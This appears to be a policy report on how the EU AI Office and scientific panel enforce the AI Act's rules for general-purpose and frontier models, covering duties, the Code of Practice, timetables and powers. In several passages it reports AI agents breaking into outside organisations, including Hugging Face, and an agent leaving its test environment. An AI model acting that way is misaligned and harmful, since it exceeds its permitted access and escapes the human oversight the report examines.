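# Enforcing the EU's rules for frontier AI: the AI Office, the scientific panel and the influence of experts

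## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and who enforces them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. The rules get stricter as the risk rises. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists nine practices that the Act bans and a longer set of "high-risk" uses. A separate chapter covers the large models that many of these products run on, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate and fine the companies that supply those models. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles this work, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

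### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Act distinguishes models from systems. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models inside it are components. The European Commission explains in its answers to companies that a model becomes a system only when a developer adds other parts, such as a user interface. The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model), reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires "significant generality". The model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and developers must be able to build it into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

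Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses a rule of thumb. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset. The definition may still exclude a narrow model above the threshold or include a versatile one below it.

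The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A company places a model on the market if it sells access through a programming interface, offers a download, or uses the model internally for processes essential to a service it provides to others. A firm that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original, so almost no one who customises a model for their own purposes becomes a provider.

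### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act places heavier duties on providers of a smaller class of GPAI models, those with systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control as examples. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction, is the characteristic worry of those this report calls frontier-risk experts, the researchers and advocates who work on severe risks from the most advanced models.

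Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gave the 10^25 figure. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word fragment in the training text), so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens.

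A provider whose model reaches the threshold, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its computation suggests, but the duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument and informs the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning from the scientific panel.

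Computation is useful as a legal trigger because a company can count it before anyone has tested the model. But a threshold based on it dates quickly, so Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it when algorithms or hardware improve enough to make it misleading. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under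 review. The delay adds to the AI Office's workload, because as training runs grow, more models pass the fixed threshold without anyone having decided that they are dangerous.

### What providers must do

Article 53 sets four duties for providers of GPAI models. As the European Commission's *Article 53* has them, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand this over when the AI Office asks;
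- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters, are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) interprets "open-source" narrowly, excluding licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

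For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. In its guidance, the European Commission counts a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control as a serious incident.

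Much of this is open to interpretation. Anybody can check whether a company has published a training summary, but competent people will differ on technical judgements such as whether its adversarial testing reflects the state of the art or its mitigation of a biological risk is adequate. The technical documentation also stays with the company until an official requests it. Enforcing much of what the Act demands of frontier developers therefore depends on people in Brussels knowing what to ask for and being able to judge the answers.

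### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice sets out concrete measures for meeting these general duties. Independent experts drafted it in a process open to industry and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright are for all GPAI providers, while Safety and Security is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that the first group of signatories had 26 companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced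 in July 2025 that the company would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it meets its legal duties, but not the duties themselves. The European Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Even full adherence to the Code does not give a company the legal presumption of conformity, which only harmonised European standards can provide. The Code is a stopgap until those standards exist.

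The Code carries more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests, because the AI Office assesses signatories against it and uses it as a point of comparison for other companies. But closer scrutiny of a company that refuses to sign takes staff time, and a company that doubts the AI Office has enough staff will worry less about it.

### The timetable and the AI Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU adopted a law, the AI Omnibus, that changed parts of the Act's original timetable. The law firm Cooley identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. The dates are now as follows.

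| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans on harmful practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
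| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

From August 2025 to August 2026, GPAI providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The European Commission presented this as a period of collaboration, and under its published policy the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers of older models have longer to comply, but this probably applies to few of the products people now use, because the leading developers often replace their models.

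The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for most systems and by a year for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the enforcement date for GPAI models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati confirmed the day after the powers took effect. This suggests that the frontier-model rules had firmer support than the rest of the Act, or at least that nobody with enough votes wanted to delay them. But the episode also suggests that passing a binding law doesn't settle matters, because EU legislators reopened this one within two years of its entry into force.

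They also widened the AI Office's enforcement role in the week before its powers over model providers began. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the wider role among the main changes. Besides the models, the AI Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act.

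### Who decides and who advises

The AI Office supervises GPAI providers and prepares enforcement decisions. The European Commission created it inside its own administration, so it has no separate legal identity. The College of Commissioners, made up of one politician from each of the 27 member states, takes the Commission's formal decisions collectively but can delegate routine ones. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states and is chaired by one of those states. The Commission describes the Board's job as coordinating how the Act works across the EU. The Advisory Forum gives general advice on matters such as technical standards. Its 174 members come from industry, academia and civil society, and the Commission chose them from more than 700 applicants. The scientific panel has a narrower and more technical role. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026),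 the Commission's announcement of the panel's appointment on 1 June, lists its subjects as GPAI models, systemic risks, classification and evaluation methods.

National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, but the Commission has the power to act against companies over GPAI models. An expert on the panel who believes a model is dangerous has to persuade officials in the AI Office, and a fine then needs the backing of politicians who must also consider trade, industry and relations with the United States.

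### Experts, law and influence

Political scientists call groups such as the frontier-risk experts epistemic communities. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas argued that governments turn to such groups when they face uncertainty, as they did over damage to the ozone layer, and that a group can make its influence last by establishing itself inside the bureaucracy. Frontier-risk experts fit the definition imperfectly, since they still disagree about how to measure the dangers they warn of. But they share a view of where the danger comes from, and a programme of testing,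 reporting and mitigation that closely resembles Article 55.

Their gains in the United States proved easy to reverse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In Europe, the corresponding duties are in a statute, which no single officeholder can cancel. On the day the Commission's powers began, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator, which is defensible as a description of its legal authority.

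Besides legal authority, a regulator needs enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, tools and access to detect a breach, prove it and defend the decision in court. Expert influence means a change in a public decision that would not have happened without the experts' advice. A seat on a panel or a familiar phrase in a regulation does not by itself show influence. Experts won binding rules in Europe while American federal policy turned away from them, but it remains uncertain whether the law can preserve that influence if few people are able to enforce it.

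## Four views on whether binding rules preserve expert influence

People who follow the AI Act closely disagree about how far a law can preserve the influence of the experts who argued for it. Some believe it protects what those experts won almost regardless of who enforces it. Others believe that a law without enough skilled enforcers binds only the companies that already want to comply. A third view is that everything depends on politicians, who have other priorities. And some people would prefer that frontier-risk experts had never gained so much influence over the law. Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Brando Benifei, the Italian social democrat who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, has supplied arguments for at least three of them.

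### The law keeps the gains in place

This view rests on how hard it is to undo an EU law. Only the Commission can propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must then accept it. Four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population can block it. Even if politicians lose interest in frontier risk, the companies' duties continue until an amendment passes.

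The AI Omnibus is the best evidence for this, because legislators left the frontier rules unchanged even though the political mood had shifted towards reducing burdens on business.

Holders of this view also believe the powers are strong. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) calls them "significant". Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, goes further in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranking them "among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed" over frontier AI. Christoph stresses that the Commission fines model providers directly. Europe's data protection law instead relies on national authorities, some of them short of staff, so its enforcement has been slow and uneven.

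The Commission has made similar claims. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). A spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The Commission argues that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans, according to an AFP report carried by Digital Journal (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026).

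A further premise is that legal duties change behaviour before anyone pays a fine. In its answers to companies, the European Commission says that the AI Office held technical dialogues with providers in the year before the Commission's powers began, to improve how providers assess and mitigate risk. A compliance team that exists because of a statute will probably still exist after the next election. The experts also have a standing place on the scientific panel, so nobody has to invite them back each time a new commissioner arrives. The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

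If all this is right, thin staffing is a temporary problem. Hiring people is much easier than passing a new law, and the Commission was already hiring when its powers took effect, as the title of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* indicates. It makes sense to pass the law first, while the political opportunity lasts, and build the office afterwards.

I find the legal half of this argument much stronger than the administrative half.

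The Act is hard to amend, which preserves its gaps as well as its duties. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, have pointed to missing rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. Adding those rules would require the same proposal, majority and coalition as repealing a duty. The Commission's assurances are also weak evidence, since an institution that wrote a law and now enforces it will rarely call it inadequate.

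The powers may also have less reach than the penalties suggest. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a market restriction can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. Because the law works model by model, enforcement would then always lag behind the model in use.

### Without capacity the law is paper

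Those who worry most about capacity start from what a company knows about its own model. It knows how much computation the training took, which dangerous abilities its testers found and which tests it chose not to run. The AI Office knows what the company has told it, plus whatever it can find out for itself. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations.
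2. Checking those declarations takes scarce skills, computing power and access to the models.
3. The AI Office has too little of these for the number of models it supervises.
4. A company that expects no check can therefore do less than the law requires at little risk.

Three groups that work on AI policy and safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this case in November 2026 in an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that systemic risk had shifted sharply during the year. They said that the newest models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that capable systems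 had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents.

The signatories asked the EU to enforce the Act and the Code fully, following up its requests for information with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked it to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about computation and evaluation results, and to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed. They added that these steps would benefit European companies.

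The request for verification is central to the capacity argument. Suppose a provider reports that its model cannot give meaningful help to somebody building a biological weapon. An official can check that the report exists and that its method sounds reasonable, but to find out whether it is true, someone has to rerun the tests with enough access and skill to draw out what the model can do. An office that can only review reports will catch careless companies but miss false claims in well-written ones.

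Pour Demain has called for at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030, according to Christoph. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups, Benifei and Voss among them, had already complained in a letter to the Commission on 18 May 2026. They wrote that the AI Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported.

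Voss has since become blunter. He is a German conservative from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, and an ally of hers, so he has little partisan reason to embarrass her. On a POLITICO podcast, he accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). He argued that its working methods do not suit such fast-changing developments and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. He also called von der Leyen's annual policy speech unambitious on digital matters and complained that the Commission had neglected AI liability since the start of its mandate. His point about working methods goes beyond the usual complaint about headcount, because a bigger office that takes a year over each file would still lose track of companies that release several models in that time.

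The Commission's own advisers share part of this diagnosis. On 16 November its chief scientific advisers and its ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It recommends that Europe expand its ability to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers, with more expertise and better testing facilities, so the advisers evidently do not think the Act's text is enough by itself. They also want the Act enforced effectively and existing law not weakened, which puts them partly in the entrenchment camp.

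Supporters of this view argue that the AI Office cannot wait until later to add staff. Christoph observes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own unit, and a larger budget does not quickly produce trained people. He also expects companies to form their habits in the first months of enforcement, with early gaps in compliance becoming accepted practice. If so, an office that reaches full strength in 2030 will inherit norms that companies set while it was weak.

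Two incidents provide some direct evidence that the regulator depends on companies to tell it when something has gone wrong. When OpenAI's agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an earlier incident in May.

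But the AI Office has sources of information besides the companies themselves. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) describes three channels: a complaints tool open to anyone, a separate one for firms that build on the models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. An engineer who knows that a safety report is false can tell the AI Office something that outside testing would not easily reveal. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns and still collect most of what people owe, partly because employers and banks report the same income. It is uncertain whether AI has enough independent sources of this kind, particularly for models that only a few employees have seen.

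### Experts advise and politicians decide

Others think the problem lies with the commissioners who take the serious decisions. On this view, a larger AI Office would mostly produce better files for commissioners who would still hesitate to act.

Reporting from Brussels gives the argument some support. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times, whose article Uuk summarises in the October newsletter, drew on more than 20 interviews. They found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, because doing so could cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. They reported that fears about competitiveness had already slowed the Act's implementation, but so had shortages of staff and money, and their article does not show which matters more.

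The search for international partners is consistent with this. Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the Act while pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that Brussels hoped a weakened President Trump would make a global pact more likely. A global agreement would be valuable in itself because incidents cross borders, and it would also remove the main political drawback of strictness at home. But if the Commission waits for one, the delay may be long.

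Benifei is the most prominent politician to stress the need for political will. He told Soares that the AI Office can already obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation and restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. He said the Commission must give it "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". He lists political backing first, but he also asks for resources and expertise and signed the May letter about resources, so he stops short of claiming that extra staff would change little. Christoph also called for existing powers to be used, saying in May, "The tools are on the table. The question is whether anyone picks them up." In July, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts published a separate letter urging the AI Office to use its powers actively, as soon as concerns arise.

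A little arithmetic shows how capacity and will are related. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the size of the punishment multiplied by its probability. For a model provider that probability has two parts:

expected fine = *d* × *s* × *F*

Here *d* is the chance that the AI Office detects and proves a breach, *s* is the chance that the Commission then imposes a fine, and *F* is the size of the fine. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €300 million. If *F* is that maximum, *d* is one in ten and *s* is one in two, the expected fine is €15 million, and doubling *d* raises it to €30 million. If *s* is only one in a hundred, doubling *d* raises the expected fine from €300,000 to €600,000, which a company of that size would hardly notice. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation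 leaves out bad publicity and the threat of losing the European market. The example still shows why the statute alone guarantees little, since it sets the maximum for *F* but leaves *d* and *s* open.

In practice, *d* and *s* also affect each other. A commissioner is more likely to approve a fine when the evidence will survive in court, so good staff can create political will. Conversely, officials who expect their superiors to shelve a case will work on something else, and good investigators will leave. Outsiders may be unable to tell for quite a while whether an office lacks staff or political backing.

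The best test would be a breach that is easy to prove. OpenAI's missing report on the May incident comes close, because showing that a company did not send a document requires no technical testing. If the Commission let such clear failures pass, a shortage of technical staff would be a poor excuse. The case is still an imperfect test, because the incident happened before the Commission could fine anyone, which gives its lawyers a reasonable ground for caution.

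The Commission rejects the charge of hesitation. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, according to Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open before the end of the month. If they do, it becomes hard to maintain the strongest version of the argument, that Brussels will not confront large American companies at all. A weaker version would still be tenable, since opening an investigation is politically much easier than ending one with a fine.

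### The case that the rules overreach

Everyone quoted so far wants the experts' influence to last, but much of European industry and the current US government see its durability as the problem. If frontier-risk experts are wrong about the dangers or the remedies, everyone will have to live with the mistake because the law is hard to amend.

European business figures argued along these lines in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), while the Act was still a draft. They objected that the European Parliament's version would heavily regulate foundation models (roughly what the Act now calls GPAI models) "regardless of their use cases". They predicted that it would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty" without dealing effectively with the challenges ahead. Their objection to regulating models as such is serious. A car maker and a hospital can use the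 same model in very different ways. On this argument, rules should apply to the use, where harm may occur, because a rule attached to the model burdens everyone downstream for a danger that may never arise.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code belongs to the same tradition, as does The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 leaders in business and science. The first of its five demands is headed "Simplification over Suffocation". The signatories call the first round of digital deregulation "a welcome start" and want binding simplification of the whole digital rulebook. They warn that Europe has a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power, and say it should no longer be satisfied with regulating what others invent.

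The American version is more openly political. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also advised suspicion when large established companies ask for safety rules, which may protect them from competitors. President Trump has since dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". Virkkunen acknowledges that Washington opposes international regulation on the grounds that it harms innovation. The United States also has a plain national interest in opposing the frontier rules, because most of the companies they cover are American and Europe has no leading developer of its own to share the cost.

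This case has got harder to make since the summer of 2026. An AI agent has left its test environment and broken into another company, so loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical, though people may dispute where it leads. The heaviest duties fall on only a few very large developers, so they explain little of the paperwork that a European start-up faces. The54's signatories do not single out the systemic-risk duties for repeal, and they accept that Europe must always protect human safety. Soares reports that the heads of several leading laboratories, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, backed a call in September to slow development. One reply is Vance's suspicion of incumbents, which deserves an answer because a company with thousands of employees can absorb a safety evaluation far more easily than a newcomer can.

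### The case that frontier risk crowds out present harms

Rights-focused critics want strict regulation of AI, but they worry about whose problems get attention. Politicians, journalists and regulators have limited time, and the more they spend on models that might escape human control, the less they have for software that already denies people benefits or misidentifies suspects.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the best-known statement of this argument in March 2023, in response to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from harms that companies are causing now, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

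In Europe the dispute extended to the Code of Practice. In March 2025 Benifei, the former Spanish minister Carme Artigas and other negotiators of the Act wrote to Virkkunen about the draft. Benifei and Artigas (2025) insisted that the Code protect society against systemic risks to "health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy" and urged her to reject any version that did not. They feared that the drafters would narrow the Act's broad term "systemic risk". The Commission's guidance now names systemic risks that are largely the concerns of frontier-risk experts. It does not name discrimination, although the Act's definition of systemic risk still includes fundamental rights.

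Rights groups also fought the AI Omnibus. In April 2026, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* called the proposal "procedurally deeply flawed" and complained that it went far beyond the technical changes the Commission had promised. After negotiators agreed on a text in May, European Digital Rights, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups urged legislators in Amnesty International's *EU* to vote it down, arguing that it weakened the Act and made it normal to reopen "hard-won fundamental rights protections". Legislators passed it anyway, and rules for AI in areas such as hiring were delayed while the frontier rules started on time, as one would expect if frontier risk were crowding out everything else.

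The pattern has another explanation. Christoph recounts that the Commission had tied the delay to technical standards that were not ready. The frontier rules could start without those standards because the Code of Practice served in their place. Amnesty and its partners blame the Omnibus on industry lobbying and deregulation, not on frontier-risk experts. Other laws also cover some of the present harms. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for the risks that ChatGPT poses to fundamental rights, elections and children.

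The institutional version of the complaint is harder to answer. Rights advocates have a place in the Act's structure through the Advisory Forum, which in November elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs. But the Forum has no equivalent of the scientific panel's qualified alert, so the law gives experts on frontier risk a formal way to issue warnings that it does not give experts on discrimination.

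### Where the facts could decide

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no evidence about Brussels will tell anyone how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a wrongly refused loan. Much of the rest concerns matters of fact:

1. *How strong are the powers in law?* The Commission maintains that providers' duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Some lawyers believe that the Act's exemption for research puts testing out of reach, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and an unreleased model is not yet a product on the market. If the sceptics are right, the statute entrenches much less than its defenders suppose.
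2. *Can the AI Office detect and prove a breach?* The answer depends on how many people it has, what they can do and whether they can get into the models. Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to obtain access to some frontier models, including Mythos. It matters a great deal whether compulsory powers have solved that problem or only given the AI Office a right it lacks the people to use.
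3. *Does the scientific panel have leverage?* One would want to know whether a qualified alert obliges the Commission to do anything, and how much the panel can learn without the AI Office's help.
4. *What has the Commission done with its powers so far?* It has sent formal requests for information. Uuk calls them "a necessary first step" but thinks that "information requests on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". The telling evidence is what happens after an unsatisfactory reply.
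5. *Is the tighter limit staff or political will?* The AI Office's short record cannot separate the two. Older regulators offer better comparisons, especially well-staffed ones that rarely punished anyone and small ones that did.

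## What the Commission can demand, order and fine

The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from providers of GPAI models, test their models, order changes and impose fines. Some articles assign a step to "the AI Office" and others to "the Commission", but this makes little legal difference. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, includes a definition that makes every reference to the Office a reference to the Commission.

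| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or when the scientific panel asks with good reason | Supply documents and answers by the deadline |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Give access to the model |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | Optional, before any request for information, access or measures | Nothing specific, but it may offer commitments |
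| Measures (Article 93) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Pay, or go to court |

A provider that refuses information, access or a measure risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules.

### How a case starts

Most cases will probably begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and expects to hold more of them now that it has formal powers. It may use those powers if the dialogues are not enough. No article sets a specific penalty for declining a dialogue, although providers have a general duty to cooperate.

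Recital 162 of the Act, as reprinted by SpringLex (2024), allows the AI Office to investigate on its own initiative or at the request of national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. It also provides for complaints from downstream providers, the firms that build AI systems on somebody else's model.

Members of the public have less access to the complaints process than the launch publicity implied. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to any person or organisation, but only for complaints about AI systems. It expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain nearly all the duties of model providers. A university researcher who finds that a model gives detailed help with a dangerous pathogen therefore cannot use the tool to report the developer for poor risk mitigation.

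The Future of Life Institute suggests an indirect route, in which anyone may complain to a national authority under Article 85, and that authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over the model if the authority's own work requires it. The Institute concedes that its reading of Article 85 is unconfirmed. Even if that reading is right, the researcher would have to persuade a national authority before the Commission had to look at the complaint.

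Downstream providers can complain directly to the European Commission. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts reasoned complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, preferably with evidence. These firms often know a model well and can tell when its documentation is missing or wrong. But they must give their names, and a start-up whose product runs on one supplier's model will hesitate to report that supplier, even though the Commission promises confidentiality.

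The people who know the most about these models work for the developers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets anyone with a professional connection to a GPAI provider report anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, whistleblowers are legally protected against retaliation for reports about the Act only from 2 August 2026. That protection comes from an EU directive, so an engineer employed in California would probably have to rely on American law or on staying anonymous.

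### Requests for information

The Commission's first compulsory step is to request information, which it can do without suspecting a breach. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 oblige a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A provider's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the response is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

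The Act sets no minimum time for a reply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, requires the Commission to weigh the provider's right to be heard against the need for speed when it sets a deadline. A provider that wants more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and officials then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler remarks in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title implied. In EU competition law, a simple request is one that a company may leave unanswered. Under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can fine the company only for an incorrect or misleading reply. To compel an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision.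 The company must then reply fully and on time or risk fines and daily penalties, and it can challenge the decision in court. The Digital Services Act has a similar pair of procedures.

Article 91 makes no such distinction, so it is unclear what the title means here. Some of the wording favours the Commission. A provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests, and *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to comply with "a request", whatever its title. But the required contents of a request closely follow those of a simple request in competition law. They include a warning about fines for bad answers, but no warning about fines for not answering and no notice of a right to appeal.

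A company fined for not replying could therefore argue that the Commission had used a form of letter that, in the Commission's own long practice, nobody has to answer. I doubt the argument would succeed against such plain wording, but litigating it could take years. It would be safer for the Commission to follow an ignored simple request with a formal decision, and to fine the company only if it ignored that too. The Commission also has a reason not to insist that every simple request is binding. Companies can generally challenge only EU acts that have binding legal effects on them, so they could take a binding request to court at once.

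### Testing the model

An evaluation lets officials check what a company has written about its model. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may evaluate any GPAI model to assess compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient, so in practice it asks for documents first. For models with systemic risk, it may also evaluate without first asking for documents in order to investigate those risks, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's consent.

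The Act itself mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation goes much further. The European Commission may require:

- access to the model's weights, meaning its parameters;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while using it;
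- any level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

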